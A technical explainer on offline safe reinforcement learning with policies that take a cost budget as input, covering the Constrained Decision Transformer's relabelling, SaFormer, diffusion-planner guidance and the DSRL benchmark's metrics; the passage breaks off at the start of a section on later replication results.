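# Policies that take a cost budget as input: return- and cost-conditioned sequence models and diffusion planners for safe offline control

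## One trained policy, many cost budgets: the problem and the tools

A control policy is a rule that maps what a robot or vehicle observes to what it does next. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with no chance to try out actions during training. Offline safe reinforcement learning also limits some measured cost, such as collisions or time spent speeding. The policy should collect as much reward as possible while keeping that cost below the limit. Most methods fix the limit for each training run. Since about 2023, researchers have also built policies that take the limit as an input, so a user can change it after training.

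Suppose a company trains a driving policy on logs from its own fleet. Reward measures progress along the route, and cost goes up by one in every time step in which the vehicle touches something, leaves the road or exceeds the speed limit. This month the vehicle runs past a school, and the operator wants a total cost of at most 10 per trip. Next month it moves to a closed test track, where 40 would be acceptable and extra caution only wastes time. The operator could train a new policy on the same logs each time the cost budget changes, but it would be more convenient to train once and enter a different number. Zero-shot budget adaptation means training one model and choosing its cost budget afterwards, without further training.

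The requested budget is the number the operator enters. The realized cost is the total the vehicle then incurs, which is not guaranteed to match the budget. A vehicle that exceeds the budget has violated the limit, while one that stays far below it is safe but may have given up reward.

### The constrained problem, and why one multiplier fits one limit

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ and a non-negative cost $c_t$. Over a whole trajectory $\tau$ these add up to a return $R(\tau)=\sum_t r_t$ and a total cost $C(\tau)=\sum_t c_t$. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the return that a policy $\pi$ earns in expectation, and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. With $\kappa$ for the requested budget, the problem is

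$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) \quad \text{such that} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \kappa .$$

The limit applies to the expected cost, so single episodes may exceed it. In the offline setting, the learner also has to rely on trajectories from other, unknown policies and cannot run its own policy to measure the cost.

Researchers often solve such a problem by replacing the limit with a price. They introduce a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and look for a solution of

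$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-\kappa\big).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy under the current weight on cost and adjusting that weight, raising it if the estimated cost is above $\kappa$ and lowering it if the estimate is below. The final policy is suited to the single weight found for one limit. Its only input is the state, so it cannot take a new $\kappa$, which would generally require a different weight and therefore a different policy.

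Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that varying $\kappa$ during training creates a moving target, which can make the multiplier unstable and cause learning to diverge. They also point out that errors in estimated cost affect these methods even at a single limit. Overestimating the return of every policy by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking of policies stays the same, but the algorithm compares the absolute value of the cost with $\kappa$. At a budget of 10, an estimate that is 5 too low lets through a policy whose true cost is nearly 15, while an estimate that is 5 too high rules out every policy whose true cost is above 5.

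The same group's benchmark results fit this account. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained BCQ-Lag, a multiplier method built on an established offline learner, on dozens of tasks. Its realized cost was about 18 times the budget on one speed-limited running task and about a sixth of the budget on another. The authors attribute such errors in this class of methods to biased cost estimates, but these results don't prove that cause.

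### Sequence models that take the target as an input

Return-conditioned supervised learning avoids the constrained optimization. The designer trains a model to predict the recorded action from the state and the total reward that followed in the trajectory. At run time, the user supplies a desired total, and the model outputs the kind of action that preceded such totals in the data.

The best-known version is the Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built on the same architecture as GPT language models. Its central quantity is the return-to-go (RTG), the reward still to come from step $t$ to the end of the episode at step $T$:

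$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} .$$

Each time step becomes three tokens: the RTG, the state and the action. The model receives the last $K$ time steps as $3K$ tokens and, at each state token, predicts the recorded action that followed. Chen and colleagues used windows of 30 or 50 steps in their Atari experiments. A causal mask restricts every prediction to earlier tokens. Training is purely supervised, with no value function or multiplier, and the loss is squared error for continuous actions and cross-entropy for discrete ones.

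During training, the RTG is computed in hindsight from the rewards each recording went on to collect. At run time, the user sets the starting RTG to the return they want, the model outputs an action, the environment returns a reward, and the surrounding program subtracts that reward from the RTG before the next step. The paper illustrates this conditioning with a toy problem in which the training data are random walks on a graph. When the model conditions on the highest possible return at each node, it produces shortest paths without needing any expert demonstrations. The paper also reports that, with plentiful data, plain imitation of the best 10 or 25 per cent of the recordings often did about as well as conditioning on return. The target may therefore be best understood as selecting a subset of the data, and a cost budget would then work in the same way.

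Extending this to cost takes one more token. The cost-to-go (CTG) is the cost still to come:

$$\hat C_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} c_{t'} .$$

The user now supplies two numbers at the start. The Constrained Decision Transformer, the first widely tested system of this kind, has this input format, and its authors give the example of requesting 80 units of reward with at most 10 of cost. After each step the program updates both:

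$$\hat R_{t+1}=\hat R_t-r_t,\qquad \hat C_{t+1}=\hat C_t-c_t .$$

With invented rewards and costs, three steps from that request look like this.

| Step | RTG given to the model | CTG given to the model | Reward received | Cost incurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 78 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 75 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 74 | 8 | | |

The subtraction happens outside the network and keeps the input up to date, but it does not force any particular action. If the vehicle in this example went on to incur 11 units of cost, the CTG would be −1. Since costs are never negative, no recorded trajectory contains such a value, and training does not determine how the network responds to it. The two requests can also conflict. If no recorded behaviour earns 80 at a cost of 10, the policy cannot meet both.

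### Planners that remove noise from a whole trajectory

A diffusion planner generates a stretch of future behaviour all at once, where a transformer policy outputs one action at a time. It borrows its machinery from image generation. Training takes a recorded trajectory segment $x_0$ and adds Gaussian noise at a randomly chosen level $k$:

$$x_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0+\sigma_k\,\epsilon,\qquad \sigma_k=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k},$$

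where $\bar\alpha_k$ shrinks as the noise level rises. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)$ learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$, with the squared error as its loss. To generate, the planner starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise bit by bit until a clean trajectory remains.

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced diffusion planning for control in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, with a system named Diffuser. Diffuser represents a trajectory as a two-dimensional array with one column per time step, each holding a state and an action. At every denoising step, it overwrites the first state with the vehicle's current state, so that every plan begins where the vehicle is. It then executes the first action of the finished plan, observes the result and plans again from fresh noise.

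Left alone, such a planner produces trajectories typical of the data, good and bad together. Guidance is the means of steering it toward a property $y$, which could be a high return or a low cost. Classifier guidance uses a separate model $p_\phi(y\mid x_k)$ that estimates how likely the noisy trajectory is to have the property. The planner shifts its noise estimate by the gradient of that model:

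$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)-w\,\sigma_k\,\nabla_{x_k}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_k).$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. The minus sign is needed because the planner subtracts the noise estimate, so subtracting the gradient from that estimate adds it to the trajectory. Diffuser applies the same idea directly to the mean $\mu$ of each denoising step, which becomes $\mu+\alpha\Sigma\nabla\mathcal J(\mu)$, where $\mathcal J$ is a learned predictor of return, $\Sigma$ is the step's covariance and $\alpha$ is a scale. To limit cost, a designer can add a cost predictor and move against its gradient. The diffusion model doesn't take the budget as an input, so the budget is easy to change later. However, the method depends on the predictor, which has to estimate cost from trajectories that are still mostly noise.

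Classifier-free guidance does without the predictor. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network with the condition $y$ as an extra input and, at random, replace $y$ with an empty value $\varnothing$. The network thereby learns both a conditional and an unconditional noise estimate. At generation time the sampler combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y,k)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k).$$

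At $w=0$ this is ordinary conditional generation. A larger $w$ exaggerates whatever distinguishes trajectories with property $y$ from trajectories in general. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance gave cleaner but less varied images. Guided samples no longer follow the distribution of recorded trajectories with label $y$, so a planner guided strongly toward "cost 10" may well produce low-cost trajectories whose cost is not 10.

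Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, brought classifier-free guidance to control with the Decision Diffuser. It denoises only states and uses a second network to infer the action that leads from one state to the next. Its guidance weight $\omega$ equals $1+w$ in Ho and Salimans's notation, so reported weights are easy to misread. A weight of 1 means plain conditioning in the Decision Diffuser but double-strength conditioning in Ho and Salimans's notation. The Decision Diffuser accepted constraints as well as returns, but those constraints were labels, not quantities. In one demonstration, some training trajectories ended inside a large circle and others ended outside a smaller one, and the planner combined the two labels to produce trajectories that ended between the circles. A cost budget is a number, so the planner must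 respond properly to budgets of 10, 20 and 40, and also to values in between, such as 27.

### Three things the budget number can mean

A designer can put the same number into a model with quite different intentions, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The cost budget can be a value to match, which is how plain supervised training teaches the model to treat it. A recorded trajectory with a total cost of 12 serves only as an example of what to do when the request is 12. When the user asks for 20, the model imitates trajectories that cost about 20, including those where the extra cost brought no extra return. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider this the central flaw in simply adding a cost token to a Decision Transformer, because training rewards the model for matching the budget, although in the CMDP the budget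 is a limit.

The budget can be read as a ceiling, which makes the trajectory that cost 12 a good example for every request of 12 or more. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this reading into its target distribution with an indicator, $\mathbb{I}[C(\tau)\le \kappa]$ in our notation, which gives zero probability to any trajectory above the limit. Among the rest, the distribution favors higher reward. Taken literally, this limit is stricter than the CMDP's because it applies to each trajectory, while the CMDP constrains only the average cost. Under this reading, spending less than the budget matters only where a higher-cost trajectory would have earned more reward.

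The budget can also be an allowance that shrinks as the policy uses it. If the operator grants 20 and the vehicle has used 15 by the middle of the trip, 5 remain. The CTG update does this subtraction automatically, but a diffusion planner that replans at every step does so only if its designer builds it in. If the planner receives 20 each time, it plans the rest of the trip as though the full budget remained.

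An allowance is compatible with either of the other readings, since the remaining 5 can be a value to hit or a ceiling to stay under. In the plain cost-conditioned transformer, a single token has all three meanings. The number is a value to match under the training loss, the user means it as a ceiling, and the run-time update turns it into an allowance.

### The benchmark and its definition of "safe"

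Nearly all the evidence on these systems comes from one benchmark, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released in 2023. It has 38 tasks across three simulators and over 75,000 recorded trajectories.

| Task family | Tasks | Steps per episode | Highest cost in the data | Budgets tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium, navigation | 16 | 500 or 1,000 | 100 to 400 | 20, 40, 80 |
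| SafetyGymnasium, velocity | 5 | 1,000 | 200 to 300 | 20, 40, 80 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 100 to 500 | 40 to 200 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 1,000 | 50 or 85 | 10, 20, 40 |

In the navigation tasks, a simulated point robot or car has to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles while avoiding hazards or staying inside a boundary. The velocity tasks set a speed limit for bodies such as a half-cheetah or a swimmer. BulletSafetyGym has balls, cars, drones and four-legged "ants" that run between boundaries or in circles. In MetaDrive, the driving simulator, cost comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding. These are combined into one total, so a realized cost of 10 could mean that the car briefly drove slightly too fast or that it hit something.

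Some budgets are harder to meet than others. In BulletSafetyGym's CarRun task, the costliest recorded trajectory has a total cost of 40, which is also the loosest budget tested, so even a policy that imitated the data indiscriminately would stay within that budget. In the harder of SafetyGymnasium's two car-circle tasks, the costliest trajectory reaches 400, while the budgets range from 20 to 80.

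To collect data for most tasks, the group trained expert policies with seven safe-learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, and kept the trajectories produced during training. For driving, they varied how aggressively a standard driver model behaved. They then merged the recordings and thinned out regions where many trajectories had nearly the same return and cost. The remaining examples are spread across the range of costs that a tester is likely to request, which suits a policy that learns by matching requests to recordings. Logs from a real fleet would probably cluster around the drivers' normal behavior. The benchmark includes filters that delete chosen regions of the data to imitate this, but its main results use the full datasets.

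DSRL reports two numbers for each policy $\pi$. Normalized reward places the policy's average return $R_\pi$ between the lowest and highest returns observed for the task:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}\times 100 .$$

Published tables often leave out the factor of 100. The maximum $r_{\max}$ carries no condition on cost, so a policy that respects a tight budget may be unable to get near the top of the scale. Normalized cost divides the realized cost by the requested budget,

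$$C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon},$$

where this $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero when the budget is zero. Above 1, the policy has overspent.

Liu and colleagues test each method with three budgets, three random seeds and 20 episodes, average the normalized costs, and label the method safe on a task if the average is below 1. Later work follows this protocol. For example, *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same budgets and number of seeds. A method with a fixed limit must be trained separately for each budget, whereas a budget-conditioned policy needs one training run for all three.

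"Safe" in these tables therefore means safe on average, not necessarily in every episode. A car that incurs no cost on nine trips and 90 on the tenth has an average cost of 9, which satisfies a budget of 10. Some variation is unavoidable in the navigation tasks because the layout is random, and hazards lie between the car and the goal in some episodes but not others.

A normalized cost below 1, averaged over budgets, also does not establish that a policy responds to its budget. A policy that ignores its budget input and always incurs a cost of 15 has normalized costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at budgets of 10, 20 and 40. The mean is 0.875, so the benchmark would label the policy safe, as it would any policy with a constant cost below about 17. Checking whether a policy responds to its budget requires the realized cost at each requested budget.

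## The Constrained Decision Transformer

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) was among the first policies tested by plotting realized cost against a range of requested budgets. Liu and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023, and newer work still builds on its format. For example, *CORMA* (2026), which handles several constraints at once, describes "traditional CDT" as background.

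CDT adds a cost token to the Decision Transformer, along with two other changes, because the token alone did not keep the policy within its budget. It outputs a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action, and it trains on extra copies of trajectories with altered return and cost labels. The relabelling matters more here because it makes the budget act more like an upper limit and less like a value to match.

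### Input, policy and loss

To choose action $a_t$, CDT takes in the RTGs, CTGs, states and actions of the last $K$ steps,

$$o_t=\{\hat R_{t-K+1:t},\ \hat C_{t-K+1:t},\ s_{t-K+1:t},\ a_{t-K+1:t-1}\}.$$

In the experiments, $K$ is 10, so the model receives at most 39 tokens at a time, while episodes last 100 to 300 steps. Late in an episode, most of the cost incurred so far lies outside this window, and the model receives information about it mainly through the CTG.

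The network maps this input to the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, from which the program draws an action:

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(o_t),\Sigma_\theta(o_t)\big).$$

Training minimizes

$$\mathbb E_{o,a}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)-\lambda\,H[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)]\big],\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The first term is small when the network gives the recorded action a high probability. The second contains the entropy $H$, which measures how spread out the distribution is, and discourages the distribution from becoming too narrow. Return and cost enter only as inputs, and the loss does not compare realized cost with a budget.

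For a Gaussian with independent action dimensions, the loss for one dimension is $e^2/2\sigma^2+(1-\lambda)\log\sigma$ plus a constant, where $e$ is the gap between the recorded action and the predicted mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\lambda$ is the entropy weight. For $\lambda$ below 1, the variance that minimises the expected loss is $\mathbb E[e^2]/(1-\lambda)$. An entropy weight of 0.1 would therefore make the variance about 11 per cent larger than it would be without the entropy term.

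Randomness can make a policy safer. Liu and colleagues explain why with a state that has three possible actions. The first two have rewards of 1 and 2 and costs of zero, and both occur in the data. The third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 10 but never occurs in the data, and the model wrongly extrapolates that it is both rewarding and safe. A deterministic policy always takes the third action and incurs a cost of 10, while a policy that chooses actions in proportion to reward takes it half the time, for an expected cost of 5.

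This is only a partial explanation. The random policy in the example can put half its probability on the two familiar actions, wherever they are. But a Gaussian has a single peak, and if that peak is on a bad action, most of the samples will land near it. The paper presents this explanation as a conjecture. Its experiments show that the stochastic policy has a large safety benefit, but not that this is the reason for it.

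### What a dataset offers at each cost

The relabelling depends on how much return the recorded trajectories achieved at different costs. The authors plot each trajectory as a point, with total cost on one axis and return on the other, and define three functions of the budget $\kappa$ for a dataset $\mathcal T$:

$$\mathrm{PF}(\kappa,\mathcal T)=\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T:\,C(\tau)\le\kappa}R(\tau),\qquad
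\mathrm{RF}(\kappa,\mathcal T)=\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T:\,C(\tau)=\kappa}R(\tau),$$

$$\mathrm{IPF}(\kappa,\mathcal T)=\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T:\,C(\tau)\ge\kappa}R(\tau).$$

The Pareto frontier PF is the best recorded return at a cost of $\kappa$ or less. The reward frontier RF is the best recorded return at a cost of exactly $\kappa$, so it is defined only for cost totals that occur in the data. The inverse Pareto frontier IPF is the best recorded return at a cost of $\kappa$ or more. An invented dataset of five trajectories is enough to show how the three differ.

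| Trajectory | Total cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 50 |
| B | 8 | 70 |
| C | 10 | 65 |
| D | 13 | 75 |
| E | 30 | 95 |

At a budget of 10, PF is 70 (trajectory B), RF is 65 (trajectory C) and IPF is 95 (trajectory E). PF cannot fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget only adds candidate trajectories, but RF can, as it does here between costs of 8 and 10.

The authors call a dataset ε-reducible with respect to $\kappa$ if

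$$\mathrm{PF}(\kappa,\mathcal T)=\mathrm{IPF}(\kappa,\mathcal T)+\epsilon .$$

In the example, $\epsilon=70-95=-25$. A negative value means that the highest-return trajectory exceeds the budget, so a learner that only maximizes reward will probably exceed it too. If $\epsilon$ is positive, the highest-return trajectory in the data is already safe, and one could ignore the cost and solve an ordinary offline problem. The authors conjecture that the best safe policy is harder to find when $\epsilon$ is smaller. They restrict this comparison to datasets for the same task, so $\epsilon$ can't be used to rank an ant task against a drone task.

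They tested the conjecture on two tasks, an ant and a drone each running between boundaries, by deleting the trajectories that exceeded the budget and earned more than those at the limit. This raised $\epsilon$, as a fraction of the highest return, from −0.040 to 0.189 for the ant and from −0.281 to 0.102 for the drone. They then trained three standard offline methods that ignore cost. The average normalized cost fell from 3.58 to 0.97 for a Decision Transformer, from 4.20 to 0.85 for BCQ (which BCQ-Lag builds on) and from 1.08 to 0.28 for BEAR, a related method.

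The improvement is unsurprising, since the deleted trajectories were the ones that combined high reward with high cost. The test supports the claim that a large $\epsilon$ makes ordinary methods safer, although two of the six method-and-task combinations still slightly exceeded the budget. The test used only two values of $\epsilon$ per task, so it is weak evidence on whether difficulty rises steadily as $\epsilon$ falls.

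### Requests that no recorded trajectory satisfies

A user of a plain Decision Transformer can request a very high return and let the model do as well as it can. This becomes risky when the user also sets a cost budget. Suppose the user of the five-trajectory dataset requests a return of 90 at a cost of 10. Trajectory E is close to the requested return but costs 30, while B stays under the budget but earns only 70. The user would presumably want something like B, since the budget is a limit and the return only a goal. However, the network receives both numbers simply as inputs, and ordinary supervised training does not determine which takes priority when they conflict.

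Lowering the return request would avoid the conflict, but the user would need to know the frontier at every budget, and a request set too low would waste reward. CDT adds training examples for conflicting requests instead. It counts a pair $(\rho,\kappa)$ of requested return and requested cost as infeasible when $\rho>\mathrm{RF}(\kappa,\mathcal T)$. The procedure has six steps:

1. Find the lowest and highest total costs in the dataset, $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$.
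2. Draw a cost request $\kappa_i$ uniformly between them.
3. Draw a return request $\rho_i$ uniformly between $\mathrm{RF}(\kappa_i,\mathcal T)$ and a preset maximum $r_{\max}$, so that the pair lies above the reward frontier.
4. Find the trajectory $\tau_i^*$ with the highest return among all those that cost at most $\kappa_i$.
5. Copy that trajectory with its states and actions unchanged, but add $\rho_i-R(\tau_i^*)$ to every RTG and $\kappa_i-C(\tau_i^*)$ to every CTG.
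6. Append the copy to the dataset, and repeat steps 2 to 6 until there are $N$ copies.

For the request of 90 and 10, step 4 selects trajectory B, with its return of 70 and cost of 8. Every RTG in the copy rises by 20 and every CTG by 2. If B took four steps, the labels might change like this:

| Step | Reward | Cost | Original RTG | Original CTG | New RTG | New CTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
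| 1 | 20 | 3 | 70 | 8 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 50 | 5 | 70 | 7 |
| 3 | 25 | 4 | 35 | 4 | 55 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 2 |

The copy ends with 20 units of return unearned and 2 units of budget unused. This cannot happen with the original labels, because the original RTG and CTG equal the return and cost that the trajectory went on to collect.

The labels have to shift by a constant because, at run time, the program subtracts each step's reward and cost from the request. If a user asks for a return of 90 and a cost of 10 and the policy reproduces B, the inputs become 70 and 7, then 55 and 6, then 30 and 2, which are exactly the labels in the copy. Scaling B's labels to start at 90 and 10 would instead give an RTG of about 64 at the second step, where the program would supply 70.

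CDT also learns from the copies to treat the budget as a ceiling. B is the best trajectory for every budget from 8 up to just under 13, when D becomes the best. Throughout that range, the relabelled data pair an ambitious return request with B's actions. A request for a return of 90 at a cost of 12 therefore leads to the same behavior as a request for 90 at a cost of 8, even though it leaves 4 units of the budget unused. Under the original labels, B was only an example of how to act for a cost of exactly 8.

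The original trajectories stay in the dataset with their original labels, though. If the user requests a return of 65 at a cost of 10, trajectory C matches the request, and the model is likely to imitate it even though B has a higher return and a lower cost. The budget acts as a ceiling when the requested return is above the reward frontier, but as a value to match when the requested return and cost are close to those of a recorded trajectory. A user who wants a ceiling should therefore request a return above the frontier.

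The relabelling also cannot produce behavior better than the recordings, since each copy is a whole recorded trajectory. Even if joining the first half of one trajectory to the second half of another would earn a return of 80 at a cost of 9, no copy contains that combination. Wang and Zhou (2025) similarly argue in *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints* that the trained policy often cannot stitch trajectories together.

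### The original experiments

The CDT experiments use five BulletSafetyGym tasks: an ant, a car and a drone running between boundaries under a speed limit, and the car and the drone running in a circle. Each step costs either 0 or 1, so a budget of 10 allows violations in up to 10 of an episode's 100 to 300 steps. At this budget, all five datasets have a negative $\epsilon$, meaning that the highest-return trajectory in each dataset exceeds the budget.

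The authors collected the data much as they later did for DSRL, but with a single safe-learning algorithm, whose cost limit they raised from 5 (10 for the circling drone) to 80. They then divided the plot of cost and return into cells and kept a fixed number of trajectories from each to thin out crowded regions. CDT's results depend to an unknown degree on the resulting coverage of costs and returns.

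All the methods in the table below had a budget of 10 and the same number of gradient steps. Each result is an average over 20 episodes for each of three seeds, as in DSRL.

| Method | Average normalized reward | Average normalized cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 82.99 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.48 | 0.74 | 4 of 5 |
| CDT without relabelling | 84.97 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
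| CDT with a deterministic policy | 86.02 | 4.55 | 0 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost token | 86.37 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories only | 71.04 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| BCQ-Lag | 79.47 | 2.67 | 0 of 5 |
| BEAR-Lag | 59.44 | 1.20 | 2 of 5 |
| CPQ | 75.92 | 2.84 | 3 of 5 |
| COptiDICE | 50.72 | 2.96 | 2 of 5 |

The last four methods need a fixed limit during training. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag both use a multiplier. CPQ penalizes actions that are unsafe according to a learned cost estimate, and COptiDICE reweights the recorded data toward the behavior of a better policy.

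CDT earns about three points less reward than the Decision Transformer with a cost token, and its cost is roughly a sixth as large. The cost-token Decision Transformer and the deterministic CDT have average normalized costs of 4.42 and 4.55, but one task, the car's running task, raises both averages considerably. On that task, the cost-token model had a normalized cost of 11.83, and the deterministic CDT reached 17.53, or violations in about 175 of 200 steps. Both earned slightly more reward there than the best recorded trajectory, so they had apparently left the range of the data to gain speed. Without that task, the averages would be about 2.6 and 1.3, and the deterministic CDT would still be over budget, but by less.

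Removing the relabelling affects the tasks more evenly. Normalized cost lies between 1.35 and 1.89 on all five, while reward rises by only two points on average. This fits the idea that, without the extra copies, the model exceeds the cost budget when the requested return and cost conflict. Removing the entropy term has little effect, although it pushes the circling car just over its budget.

CDT's normalized costs range from 0.45 on the car-running task to 0.88 on the drone-circling task, all below the budget. Some of this gap may arise because the best available trajectory need not use the whole budget. An average across tasks cannot distinguish this effect from unnecessary caution.

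The CDT paper presents the comparison with imitation as evidence that CDT does more than copy its data. A model that imitated only the safe trajectories also met the budget everywhere, but earned 12 points less reward. However, that model copied safe trajectories with high and low rewards alike, while CDT could be conditioned on a high return. A stronger test would be to imitate only the safe trajectories with the highest rewards, but none of the imitation baselines does exactly this. The closest one imitated trajectories near the Pareto frontier, including those above the budget, and reached a reward of 88.91 with a normalized cost of 2.24.

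Another of those baselines copied only trajectories whose cost was near the threshold of 10. Its cost averaged 1.14 times the budget, but on individual tasks its normalized cost ranged from 0.00 for the running car to 3.57 for the running drone. Training almost entirely on trajectories that cost about 10 therefore does not guarantee that the policy's own cost will be close to 10.

### Changing the request after training

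"Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning" tested whether one trained CDT could follow different cost budgets by varying the budget while holding the target return constant. Within the range of costs in the data, realized cost rose with the budget and stayed below it.

When the requested budget exceeded the highest cost in the data, CDT's realized cost leveled off. The comparison model imitated actions given only the current state and the trajectory's total cost. Its cost rose sharply for the running car, and its reward dropped on other tasks. Because this model had no history, return request or updated budget, the experiment does not show which of these kept CDT stable.

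It is also easier to extrapolate to a budget above any cost in the data. If no recorded trip had a cost above 80, a driver with a budget of 200 effectively has no limit and can safely carry on as before. A harder test would be a budget below the lowest recorded cost, or one in a gap in the middle of the data, where relabelling would attach the request to a trajectory from the near side of the gap.

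A second experiment held the cost request fixed and kept raising the return request. CDT's reward rose and then leveled off, while its cost stayed within the budget. Without relabelling, the cost kept rising until it passed the limit. This is the most direct test of whether the relabelled copies serve their purpose, and the result is what the worked example suggests.

Liu and colleagues list several remaining weaknesses. CDT has no theoretical safety guarantee, and poorly chosen targets can still degrade its performance. It also needs to observe reward and cost immediately after each action to update its two targets. A fleet operator who learns of a traffic violation weeks later could not use the method as described.

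### Lucky trajectories

The frontiers assume that a policy could reliably reproduce any recorded trajectory, but this can be false when a trajectory's outcome depended on chance. A reckless car may meet no obstacles on one trip and finish quickly with no cost, so that trip looks like the best driving in the dataset.

Relabelling makes such an error worse, because step 4 searches for the highest return at an acceptable cost. It would select a lucky trip with a cost of 2 and a return of 90 at every budget from 2 up to the cost of the next trajectory with a higher return. The algorithm would then copy the reckless actions under many labels, most of them for tight budgets.

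The paper tests two countermeasures. The first sometimes pairs a request with a trajectory near the frontier instead of the one exactly on it, with closer trajectories more likely to be chosen. The second, which is optional, deletes trajectories from sparsely populated cells of the cost and return plot, on the assumption that lucky trajectories are rare. The paper tests each separately on the running drone, training CDT after giving between 0.1 and 2 per cent of high-cost trajectories false labels with low cost and high reward. Sampling near the frontier kept the normalized cost below 1 at all five contamination levels. Deleting trajectories from sparse cells did so at four, but the cost reached 1.32 at 2 per cent, and some of the deleted trajectories were legitimate.

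The paper reports no result for contaminated data without either countermeasure, so it is hard to tell how much either one helped. Randomly mislabelled recordings are also easier to spot than recordings that did well by luck in a variable environment, where fortunate starts may fill a whole region of the plot. Liu and colleagues concede that relabelling may still fail on very noisy datasets. They later built a similar corruption into DSRL as an optional filter.

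### SaFormer

*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2023) describes another budget-conditioned transformer from the same year as CDT. It also takes cost tokens, but it checks each action before executing it. The model receives the remaining budget as a CTG and the original budget as a second, constant token. The difference between the two is the cost incurred so far.

The user of SaFormer does not supply a return request. At each step, the system goes through the following procedure:

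1. From the two cost tokens and the recent history, the transformer predicts a distribution over the return still to come, and draws 128 values from it.
2. For each value, it predicts a distribution over actions in the current state and draws one action.
3. A second transformer, which the authors call a critic, estimates the future cost that would follow each action. The system discards every action whose estimate exceeds the remaining budget.
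4. The system executes the surviving action with the highest sampled return. If none survives, it draws new candidates.

The critic learns by regression on the costs that followed each step in the recordings, without the bootstrapped value updates used in methods such as CPQ. An added penalty applies when its estimate rises from one step to the next, because the remaining cost cannot increase.

CDT trains the model to respond to return and cost targets that can't both be met. SaFormer tries to avoid such pairs by sampling the return target from values that appear attainable from the data at the given budget. It takes the highest of up to 128 samples, which favors optimistic values, and no part of the system checks whether the chosen return is realistic. The system does check cost, but the check is only as accurate as the critic's estimate. The published algorithm's only fallback is to sample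 again, which may not help once the budget has run out.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments are hard to compare with CDT's. They use three simulated legged robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, and data that earlier researchers had not recorded for safety work. Cost is the total torque applied to the joints, so it accumulates at every step rather than only when something goes wrong. Each of the nine datasets has four budgets, set at the 10th, 20th, 30th and 50th percentiles of the recorded costs.

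On HalfCheetah, one trained model per dataset met 11 of 12 budgets. That count overstates its performance, because the four budgets for one of the three datasets differ by less than 1 per cent, from 4,490 to 4,526, and even an unconstrained Decision Transformer incurred a cost of 4,532. In the appendix results for all three bodies, SaFormer met 26 of 36 budgets: 11 on HalfCheetah, 10 on Hopper and 5 on Walker2d. It met all nine of the loosest budgets but only four of the nine tightest. On one Walker2d dataset, it incurred a cost of 3,039 when given a budget of 1,877.

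The critic accounts for most of SaFormer's success at staying within budget. At the three looser budgets, SaFormer exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 cases with the critic and in 22 of 27 without it. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the version without the critic incurred costs of 4,305, 4,308 and 4,306 for budgets of 4,215, 4,224 and 4,266, so the cost tokens had almost no effect on its behavior. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem with their own cost-token baseline and addressed it through the training data, while SaFormer addresses it when selecting actions.

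Zhang and colleagues also tested budgets lower than any cost in the training data, which the CDT experiments did not. They removed the lowest-cost trajectories from a HalfCheetah dataset and requested costs between 3,700 and 3,900. The model's costs moved in the right direction but exceeded every target, ranging from 4,046 to 4,164. They then ran the policy in the simulator, added 200 of its trajectories to the data, labeled with their true costs, and continued training. The retrained policy met every budget, with a cost of 3,656 at the tightest.

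## Later tests of whether the Constrained Decision Transformer meets its budget

The original CDT experiments covered five tasks with fairly short episodes, and CDT met its budget on all five. Other groups have since run it as a baseline for their own methods, on up to 38 tasks, and found budget violations much more often. Their results also conflict, sometimes on the same task.
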